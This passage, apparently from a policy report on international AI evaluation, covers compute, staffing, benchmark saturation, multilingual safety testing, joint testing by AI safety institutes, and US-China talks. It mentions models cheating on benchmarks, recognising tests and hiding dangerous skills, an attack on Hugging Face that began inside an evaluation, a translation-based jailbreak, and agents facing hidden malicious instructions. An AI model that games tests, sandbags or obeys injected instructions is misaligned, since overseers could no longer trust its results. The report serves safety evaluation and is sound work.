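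Britain's AI Research Resource also gives computing time to researchers who apply successfully. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, had 5,448 Nvidia chips when it opened fully in July 2025. The government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

The European Union has set up 19 "AI factories", centres built around supercomputers that researchers and startups can use. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that preparations have begun for seven larger "gigafactories" and that she expects the projects to mobilise about €30 billion (*Costa*, Report.az, 2026).

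In late 2025 the IndiaAI Mission offered more than 38,000 chips for rent at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour each. At that price, a server with eight chips costs roughly $1,000 a week and can run many of the models whose weights anyone can download.

These schemes work well for testing downloadable models, which evaluators can modify and run on public hardware. They help much less with closed models, because evaluators without the weights can't run those models themselves, however many chips they have. A government that wants outsiders to test closed models should therefore pay for tokens as well as chips. Evaluators also compete for computing time with startups and scientists who want to build AI, so reserving a share for evaluators would help. The schemes mainly serve their own countries or regions, so an evaluator in Nairobi can't rely on any of them.

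### Staff and pay

Staff are harder to find than computing time. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, which is a lot for a government body, but OpenAI employs thousands of people. The new embedded evaluations will add to the shortage. If each of the five developers with CAISI agreements hosted one team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, the work would require 30 specialists.

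Governments pay these specialists much less than developers do. The British institute's job adverts in 2025 offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $86,000 to $193,000), and ordinary American civil servants can't earn much more than the top of that range. Anthropic's adverts for researchers at the time commonly offered salaries starting at around $300,000, not counting shares. If a specialist at a developer costs $500,000 a year in total, CAISI could hire about 20 at that rate and would have almost nothing left for computing. Institutes can offer work that no company can, such as comparing rival developers' unreleased models, and this probably attracts some people who could earn more elsewhere.

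Evaluators also need skills beyond running tests, including security engineering. Adamczewski and Bloom had to design their benchmark on the assumption that a model might try to cheat. The model works in one sealed environment and a program checks its proof in another, and neither has internet access. The checker guards against tricks such as redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. Cyber tests are riskier, since the attack on Hugging Face began inside an evaluation. An institute without good security engineers may do less harm by leaving the most dangerous tests to others.

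Marking the answers takes experts too. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, but most safety questions have no such checker. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another mathematics project, First Proof, in which models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Thirty expert referees marked 39 submissions, with two or three on each, and the organisers would have to find referees again for every new system. Similarly, an evaluator needs biologists to judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work.

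The Panel suggests several remedies, including technical secondments to regulators, regional residencies, and joint doctorates between leading universities and partner universities elsewhere. It doesn't say how well they have worked. Secondments are the fastest because the person already has the skills, but that person eventually returns to their employer. If the employer is an AI developer, the secondment also creates a conflict of interest. A joint doctorate takes several years, longer than many benchmarks stay useful, but its graduates can train others if there are jobs for them at home with competitive pay. Without those jobs, the doctorate may lead a country's best evaluators to move abroad, to places like San Francisco.

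### Why tests expire

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer be used to compare them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Saturation is a bigger problem for tests of dangerous abilities. A low score on a hard test is some evidence that a model lacks the ability, but once models pass every available test, evaluators can't rule out danger until someone builds a harder one.

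Answers also leak into training data, and a model that has memorised them may fail on similar questions it hasn't seen. Epoch AI tried to prevent this by choosing 68 problems that nobody had solved. Its results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of them as solved by October 29, less than two months after the benchmark's launch. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which published more than 700 proofs in October. None of the models Epoch had tested by then had training data recent enough to include a solution.

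For later models, Epoch can drop every problem solved before the model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This is fair, but it removes the problems on which the models differed. All five models from the first round score zero on the 51 problems that were still unsolved in late October.

Evaluators increasingly keep their questions private instead. This slows leaks but makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, which even careful testers make. In July 2026 the organisers of another benchmark of open mathematics problems withdrew two problems because their checking programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. Secrecy also does not fully protect a test of a closed model, since the developer may see the questions when the model runs on its computers.

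Models that recognise a test are a harder problem, because new questions may not help. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025 by asking models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. The experiment did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and newer models may well score higher. The Panel warns that a model with this ability could hide dangerous skills during a test, whether or not someone had instructed it to.

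More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognise, but they cost more to build. White-box access can also help. The Panel also recommends monitoring how systems behave in real use after release. Incident databases at MIT and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already collect some of this evidence. Developers have more of it in their usage records, but no common standard exists for analysing those records without invading users' privacy. Developers have no usage records for downloaded models.

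### Languages without tests

AI developers and evaluators cover only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. Lack of data does not fully explain the gap. The Panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 languages already have enough data, digital tools and social support for AI systems to include them in a useful way.

A 2023 experiment shows why testing in several languages matters for safety. Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University took 520 harmful requests in English, machine-translated them into other languages, sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4 and translated the replies back. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1% of the requests in English and about 53% in Zulu. For 79% of the requests, it gave harmful help in at least one of four languages with little training data (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani).

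GPT-4 is long out of date, and the same experiment would probably give lower numbers on current models. But UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of a brief that the UN Panel published in November 2026, reports that users can still bypass safety protections more easily in some of these languages. This endangers English speakers too, because an attacker who knows no Zulu can use machine translation, as the Brown researchers did. A safety test that uses only English would not find this weakness.

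Testing for ordinary failures requires people who know the language. If a model does badly on a test machine-translated from English, the translation may be at fault. The UN brief recommends that countries develop evaluation sets with native speakers. These should be affordable, since most won't need agents that run for days. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the brief's finding that data and its governance have the highest reuse value of any investment in AI capacity, yet currently get the least money. For example, a country could use part of a carefully built collection of medical questions to adapt a model and reserve the rest for testing, since training on the test questions could inflate the model's score.

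### Help for countries with little capacity

The main international offer of help is the UN-supported Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. According to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), the idea came from a UN advisory body, and Saudi Arabia and Kenya took the first steps. The advisory body's 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of the international AI governance initiatives it sampled.

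The network has grown quickly. By July 2026, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). By November, it had 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), but this count does not show how many of them could evaluate an AI model. The network's remit is also much broader than safety. At a session on its launch in February, an Indian official described plans to teach AI in every university course. This would be useful and might eventually produce some evaluators, but it would not by itself create a team that can test an agent.

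UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. He repeated the proposal on November 23 at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, where he called for comparable assessments and for stronger national capacity to test AI in local conditions. In an earlier speech, he listed ways to finance such work, including philanthropy, loans on easy terms, computing credits, fellowships and shared regional centres. Evaluators could use all of these but would have to compete with schools, hospitals and startups for the money. The fund should therefore set aside a fixed share for evaluation.

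Its prospects are uncertain. Private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and Guterres called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison, in another speech published by the United Nations. He leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so someone else will have to raise the money. Governments are at least growing more interested. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from about 50 a year earlier (*A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*).

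### A few shared centres or many national ones

The main argument for a few shared centres is cost. If each of the network's 27 centres repeated all of Epoch's attempts on the Erdős problems, they would spend about $6 million in total to learn roughly what one centre could learn for $220,000. A shared centre could use some of the savings to give a model more attempts at each task, which is how Epoch found the additional solutions. It could also pay competitive salaries and maintain one properly secure laboratory. Developers would find it harder to ignore a centre that represented 30 governments than a three-person office in one ministry. The Panel similarly argues that building AI may take coalitions of countries that pool their money, computing power and talent.

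The case for national centres is that many dangers depend on how people use a system. Gill points out that risks arise wherever someone deploys AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only in a few American and Chinese laboratories. A shared centre in Geneva could test a model's knowledge of medicine, but its staff would probably not know how nurses in northern Ethiopia phrase their questions. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wants investment in local infrastructure, datasets and training for similar reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. A government with no evaluators of its own would also struggle to judge a shared centre's report, or to notice that the centre had left out a test the country needed.

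When countries share a centre, a single disruption can also affect them all. In June 2026, the United States embargoed Anthropic's latest models for two weeks (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week*, 2026). A shared centre outside the United States that was testing those models would have had to stop, leaving all its members without results. National centres would also have lost access, but not all of them would have been testing those models.

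The best arrangement probably depends on the test. Testing models on long agent tasks, cyberattacks and biological weapons requires expensive computing, rare experts and strong security, so a few shared centres should do most of it. There should be at least two, in different countries, so that one political decision can't stop all of this testing. National teams are better placed to test local languages and uses, and they can start small. Two or three engineers with rented chips, working with nurses who speak Tigrinya, could find faults that a much richer institute would miss. Neighbouring countries with a common language, such as Swahili, could share the cost of a test in it. Secondments would connect the national teams and shared centres, since a national evaluator who spent a year at a shared centre would contribute knowledge of a local language and take home experience with frontier models.

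## How can institutes in different countries test together and trust each other's results?

An institute can use a foreign institute's results only if it trusts how that institute got them. Since 2024, nine countries and the European Union have tried to build that trust through a network of their AI safety institutes.

### The network of institutes

The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and became its first chair, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no Latin American members.

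After talks in San Diego in December 2025, the members removed "safety" from the group's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the official reasons for the new name as long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United States had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier, which probably made the old name awkward.

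The members also narrowed their focus to the science of testing, having planned at the launch to work on AI-generated content and risk assessments as well. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement, which are set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their aim before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. They could not agree on how much evaluators should disclose about dangerous abilities, or on how flexible a common report template should be. The United States still takes part, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the same list.

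The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and released its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance covers tests that a program scores, often with the help of another language model. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results. Much of what a government would want to know about severe risks falls in these areas. Members plan to work on agent testing next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

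### What the joint tests taught

Members have learned most from testing the same models together. The third joint exercise had two separate parts, and two members have since run a smaller exercise of their own.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, late 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths and reading comprehension; questions in 14 languages (US only) | Prompts, output limits, software |
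| Second, early 2025 | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Translation, human markers, computing set-up |
| Third, 2025: leaks and fraud | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | One closed and one open model, unnamed | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages | Translation, marking, model settings |
| Third, 2025: hacking | Britain, the EU's AI Office, Australia | Two open models, unnamed | 119 hacking puzzles | Randomness, budgets, tools, prompts |
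| Singapore–Korea, 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three unnamed models | 12 routine office tasks for agents | Almost all the testing software |

The first exercise used old, easy benchmarks because the institutes wanted to study their own methods. On the maths test, Singapore initially reported a score of 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, with a margin of error of half a point on the American score. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the teams shared their code and logs to find out why the scores differed. Their programs extracted the model's answers in different ways and set different limits on the length of its output. Once the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

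The gap on the reading test came instead from how each country prompted the model. Britain gave it basic instructions and reported a score of 73.3, while the United States told it to reason step by step, spent time refining the prompt and got 82.7. Both scores are valid, but the American one is closer to what the model can do with help, and the British one is closer to what it does when nobody has tuned the prompt. A government that saw only one score could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

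The second exercise showed that translation can change what a test measures. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, including some that invited the model to violate copyright. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found one such prompt about T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless under Canadian law.

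Marking the answers caused more trouble. A language model judged every answer, and people who checked its judgements disagreed with more than 5% of them in six of the ten languages, and with 18.9% in Japanese. Usually the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge had marked the answer as safe because of the warning. Safeguards in every language performed within about 10 to 15% of their English level, so the judge's errors could have hidden or exaggerated the differences between languages. Vij and colleagues therefore reported the human verdicts, although they acknowledge that annotators sometimes changed their minds on rereading an answer. Most of the results also come from a single run.

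Agents made translation even harder, because the institutes had to translate parts of the software tools as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an innocent user's task led to a file or web page with hidden malicious instructions, the agents did better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that the agents were worse at operating the tools in Farsi, so an institute that looked only at the pass rate would have mistaken incompetence for safety. The team expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

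Model judges were also less reliable at judging agents. The better of the two judges disagreed with human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language.

The AI Office helped run the hacking part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The choice of benchmark affected success there far more than any setting did. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped, though extra spending did help on Epoch AI's Erdős problems, and Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models might make better use of a larger budget. Simple mistakes also affected results. In one puzzle, the instructions were to open "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

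The exercise also tested temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The detailed analysis finds that Model E performs worse at higher temperatures, but the list of key findings names Model F. The charts and several other analyses support Model E, so the key findings probably contain a small error. An institute that read only the key findings would tune the wrong model.

The United States does not appear among the participants in the second and third exercises, but the hacking part used an American version of one benchmark, which CAISI had adapted and published.

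### Why two honest institutes can disagree

Before looking for a fault in anyone's method, institutes should check whether chance could explain the gap. Suppose two institutes test the same model on 100 tasks each, and it succeeds on 30% of them at one institute and 42% at the other. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 100) ≈ 0.067

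The gap of 0.12 is therefore about 1.8 standard errors. Two institutes with identical methods would see a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

With 400 tasks each and the same success rates, the standard error halves to about 0.034 and the gap becomes 3.6 standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 comparisons. The institutes should then look for a difference in method, such as the prompts, the marking, or the version of the model each tested.

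This calculation assumes that each institute draws its own tasks at random from the same pool and that results on different tasks are independent. Real exercises often break these assumptions. If both institutes use the same tasks, they should compare results task by task, which usually lets them detect smaller differences. If they run a few tasks many times, they learn less about how the model would do on other tasks than they would from the same number of runs on different tasks.

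*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise by institutes in Singapore and Korea, with 12 scenarios in which an agent does ordinary work with sensitive information. In one, the agent schedules a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the last meeting. The notes from that meeting also discuss whether to sue the company, so the agent has to leave this out of the emails to outsiders. The institutes shared the scenarios, the marking criteria and the model that judged the results, but each built its own testing software.

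On the six scenarios that Singapore designed, Model B did everything correctly and safely in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore and 21 of 60 in Korea. By the formula above, that gap is 2.6 standard errors. But the 60 runs were ten repeats of each scenario, so one unusual scenario could account for much of the gap. The institutes' results matched on at least one scenario, an employee-onboarding task that Model B completed correctly and safely every time in both countries.

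They also agreed about safety. Model B met every safety criterion in 60 of 60 runs in Singapore and 59 of 60 in Korea, so nearly all of the disagreement was about whether it finished the job correctly. A government worried about leaks could have relied on either result for these six scenarios. Singapore's is slightly stronger because in Korea the agent sometimes never reached the step where it might have leaked something, and 5.5% of the safety criteria there had nothing to apply to.

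Nobody can tell from this exercise what caused the gap in correctness, because the two countries' test setups differed in too many ways. Korea connected its agents to some live services, while Singapore used local or imitation ones. They also set different limits on how long an agent could work. Both used a language model to play the user, but Korea's agents reached it through a tool, while Singapore's conversed with it directly.

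The simulated user could spoil a run. In a scenario about booking a flight to Jeju, South Korea, one agent said it could not verify the booking. The simulated user then invented a confirmation number and a flight to Narita, Japan.

Baek and colleagues deliberately kept the differences between the two set-ups to see which findings would appear in both. To find the cause of a disagreement, the institutes would have to swap one component at a time, for example by running Singapore's agent with Korea's tools.

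### From comparing results to accepting them

Under mutual recognition, a government acts on another country's test report without repeating the test. Institutes would probably need to take six steps to get there:

1. **Shared vocabulary.** The network's guidance defines its main terms, but it acknowledges that others use "evaluation" and "benchmark" differently.
2. **Shared protocols.** NAAIMES recommends that institutes always mark answers in the same way when they compare models, but lets them adapt prompts when they want to see a model's best performance. They should keep full logs and record the model version, the company serving the model, and every setting. Agents still need a protocol.
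3. **Reference tasks.** Institutes would agree on a fixed set of tasks and on the correct scores for a model with downloadable weights. Each would run that set before testing a new model. Singapore's original maths score would have failed such a check and exposed the fault immediately.
4. **Exchange of staff.** Written protocols leave out habits that people notice only by working together. In the first joint exercise, experts met weekly and debugged one another's code.
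5. **Accreditation.** An outside body would check that an institute follows the protocols and employs competent people.
6. **Acceptance.** A government would agree in advance which foreign reports it will rely on, and for what purpose.

The network has made progress on the first two steps and has practised parts of the next two. Accreditation and acceptance are much further off, because a government that accepts a foreign report takes responsibility for any mistakes in it.

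Metrology, the science of measurement, shows how long it can take for institutes in different countries to accept each other's results. Seventeen countries signed the Metre Convention in 1875, and in 1889 members received official copies of the metre and the kilogram to use as references. Common guidelines for judging the competence of testing laboratories followed in 1978, and the first international vocabulary of metrology in 1984. In 1999, 124 years after the convention was signed, measurement institutes from 38 countries agreed to recognise one another's standards and calibration certificates. Accreditation bodies signed a parallel agreement a year later.

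The institutes that signed in 1999 agreed to compare their measurements regularly, run a quality system and let foreign experts review their claims. Each institute is recognised only for particular measurements, so other countries may accept its work on mass but not on temperature. AI institutes could copy this. Kenya's could earn recognition for safety tests in Kiswahili long before it had the money to test AI systems' hacking abilities, and Britain's could earn it for hacking tests first.

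Even metrologists lost trust in their main reference for mass. Around 1990, they compared the national copies of the kilogram with the original near Paris and found that the masses had drifted apart by about 50 micrograms over a century. They could not tell whether the copies had gained mass or the original had lost it. In 2019, they replaced the object with a definition based on a constant of nature. The change took years, partly because British and American measurements of that constant had disagreed by more than their stated errors could explain.

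AI institutes can move faster because they can copy a test in seconds instead of carrying a metal cylinder across an ocean. But their reference tasks also stop being useful sooner, so they would need to replace the tasks every year or two and run the old and new sets side by side for a while to keep results comparable.

Someone would have to maintain the reference tasks, and Britain's role as coordinator for 2026 is not permanent. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests joint funding that could pay for a secretariat and help members with few resources take part. A secretariat to maintain the tasks would be a sensible first use of that money, because they would be of little use without upkeep.

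### Tests and secrets that institutes can't pass around

The joint exercises mostly avoided the need for secrecy by using public benchmarks and models that anyone could download. Tests for weapons-related abilities do need secrecy, because a good set of questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one, and a leak would also spoil the test.

Canada's institute has proposed, in UK AISI's summary, that evaluators be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous material, such as biological or hacking datasets and details of how they got past a model's safeguards. The rule is reasonable, but it means outsiders learn least about the tests they would especially want to check.

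A trusted host can run a test without passing the questions on. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme in which outside groups submit datasets and NIST runs leading models on them. Developers can also submit models for testing on data they can't train on. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* lists the programme's first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. A similar host could let the Kenyan and Japanese institutes use each other's sensitive tests without exchanging them. The institutes would still have to give the host their questions, and some governments would not trust an American agency with questions about their own weak points. Members could take turns as host, or choose a host for each subject.

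Institutes can also share a harmless imitation of a secret test. Two biology teams could write ordinary laboratory questions in the same format as their dangerous ones, then compare their scores and marking. If these matched, each team would have more reason to believe the other's secret result. This would catch faulty software and careless marking, but it would miss mistakes in the dangerous questions.

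An institute also needs a developer's permission to share that developer's secrets. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They could do this because the developers had given both institutes access. A third institute would have needed the developers' permission to see the logs. An access agreement could settle in advance which foreign institutes may receive the full results and which may see only a summary.

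The network also withholds less dangerous details about the models it tests. The report on the second exercise names both models but does not reveal which one got which scores, and later reports do not name the models at all. This keeps attention on the methods and probably helps the network's relations with developers. It also prevents anyone outside the exercise from repeating the tests on the same models, although the network has agreed that evaluations should in principle be repeatable.

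### The case for a network outside government

Even if government institutes solved these problems, a new minister could still change their priorities, as happened in the United States, and they might still hesitate to criticise a partner country's work. Academics and non-profits can publish a disagreement without causing a diplomatic incident. They also work in countries that have no institute in the network.

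Governments already use outside experts, but governments set the terms. Australia drew on the Gradient Institute and the University of New South Wales, among others, for the third joint exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). NIST has a consortium of about 280 outside organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not made records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments public, and that it changed the group's name and scope after a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Members of such a body can advise the government, but they can't set its agenda.

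If outside evaluators had their own network, they could choose what to test and agree on common terms with developers. The AI Evaluator Forum has made a start with its open letter on access. Evaluators acting together could also refuse conditions that a small non-profit might feel obliged to accept on its own.

Such a network would have no classified knowledge and no legal power over developers. Many of its members would depend on the same few donors, and some would compete for the same contracts, which would give them a reason to keep their best methods to themselves. It would therefore work better as a check on the government network than as a replacement for it.

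University teams in ten countries could rerun the whole second joint exercise without anyone's permission, because the prompts and the weights of both models are public. This time they could do several runs in every language, have more people mark the answers, and publish whatever they found.

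## Can evaluation work across the divide between the United States and China?

China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes, so no Chinese government team has taken part in its joint tests. That is a large gap, because American and Chinese institutions build most of the world's notable AI models.

### What each government wants

The Trump administration does not want international bodies to have authority over AI. It opposed the UN Panel in the General Assembly, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as rejecting "any form of globalist regulation". The administration worries about authoritarian influence and also argues that such regulation would hold back a technology in which America leads.

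The United States has participated in some of the UN's work. In July 2026 the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all 193 member states, where the Panel presented its report. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty.

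The administration relies on agreements that American developers can leave, and it has put security agencies in the lead on early access to the most capable models. It prefers to choose its international partners. In June, 34 countries joined it in signing a pro-growth statement on AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. CAISI still works with the other institutes in the network. The administration therefore seems to object less to international evaluation itself than to evaluation by a body in which China has an equal say.

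China wants the UN at the centre of global AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports an international institution within the UN framework and calls for testing and assessment based on levels of risk. Chinese officials argue that all countries should have an equal voice, and that exclusive groups leave poorer countries behind. Some Chinese academics also want more outside scrutiny. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) argues that companies' self-assessments are far from enough once AI agents act in the real world. It calls for more independent third-party assessment and a unified way to report incidents.

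China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Officials say it will be a platform for cooperation on innovation and will help countries build their own AI. Many governments want this help. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Speakers at a Brookings discussion a few days after the signing noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and saw the organisation as a matter of appearances, without clear commitments. A few days is too soon to judge a new body, but nothing in its public description so far obliges members to test anything.

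The Chinese proposal closest to evaluation comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. In July 2026 it launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems, which calls on organisations worldwide to pool their testing capabilities and benchmarks. American evaluators would want to know who chooses the tests and whether partners could publish a bad result for a Chinese model without CAICT's approval. Chinese evaluators would have the same questions about CAISI, which is also a government body.

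Each government also tests for political content that the other would not accept as a safety issue. Chinese providers of public chatbots need a security assessment before launch. The February 2024 technical standard for these assessments calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the first risks listed include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. When CAISI tested models from China's DeepSeek in 2025, it measured how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. A joint test would have to leave out both kinds of political content. Plenty would remain to test, since speakers at the Brookings discussion said that the *International AI Safety Report*'s main categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) also appear in Chinese AI law.

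### The talks that began in September

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

The current talks are part of trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue within those negotiations in September 2026, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another exchange in November. The two governments' accounts of the meeting even use different terms for the subject. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety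 talks*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry wrote about AI.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave the date as November 27, but no public account of a session that day seems to have appeared. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 was a separate leaders' summit. Five days later, Gilad Abiri's commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin (财新网), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the exchange as due in November.

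Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Chinese side may have wanted to settle definitions first. In October, 华尔街见闻 republished, as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account, which had spoken to people involved in the negotiations, suggested that the governments would need to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what happens to a government that fails to report one. Neither government appears to have published any test result, method or definition from the talks.

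The Shenzhen summit produced promises with few details. Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what they would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes that understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

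The incident channel could do more for shared evidence. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how one government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in offers a partial model, because a team of outsiders investigated the agents' motives. After an incident between the two countries, a developer could open its records to a similar team, and the channel could carry the team's report. Beijing would probably trust that report more if the team included someone from a third country.

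The investor Stephen Wu points out that for this channel to work, the governments have to define an "incident" and decide who answers at each end. The channel is also useful only after something has gone wrong, so Abiri argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

The talks could easily stall. They depend on the trade negotiations, and the tariff truce runs only until January 10, 2027. In the week of the summit, the United States tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres. Trump's party had also just lost both chambers of Congress. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, says in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that the loss leaves Trump less room to deliver what he has promised.

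### What scientists have already agreed

Scientists from the two countries have agreed on more than their governments have, perhaps because nobody has to carry out what they sign. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which produced the Venice proposal for global funds, have also dealt directly with evaluation. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed a statement with five "red lines". They wrote that no AI system should:

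- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own
- consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand its abilities or its likelihood of crossing the other lines

The signatories said developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that a model will not cross these lines. They also wanted researchers to turn the lines into practical tests before any model came close to crossing them. At a later meeting in Shanghai, in July 2025, participants called for outside evaluation before deployment and proposed a coordinating body through which national AI safety authorities would share information about risks and standardise their test protocols.

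The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their priorities for evaluation include more precise and repeatable measurements, better audit techniques, and secure facilities where outsiders can test a model without exposing its developer's secrets. They also identified "areas of mutual interest", where competitors benefit from sharing safety research because sharing it gives none of them much of an advantage.

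The participants chose to attend, and most were already worried about AI risk, so their agreement does not show what a typical scientist in either country thinks. They also did not sign on behalf of their governments. But an American or Chinese official who wants to propose a joint test can start from wording that prominent scientists in both countries have accepted.

### Lessons from the nuclear test ban

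Countries that distrust each other have shared technical evidence before. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, and its negotiators had to plan for both cheating and false accusations by states.

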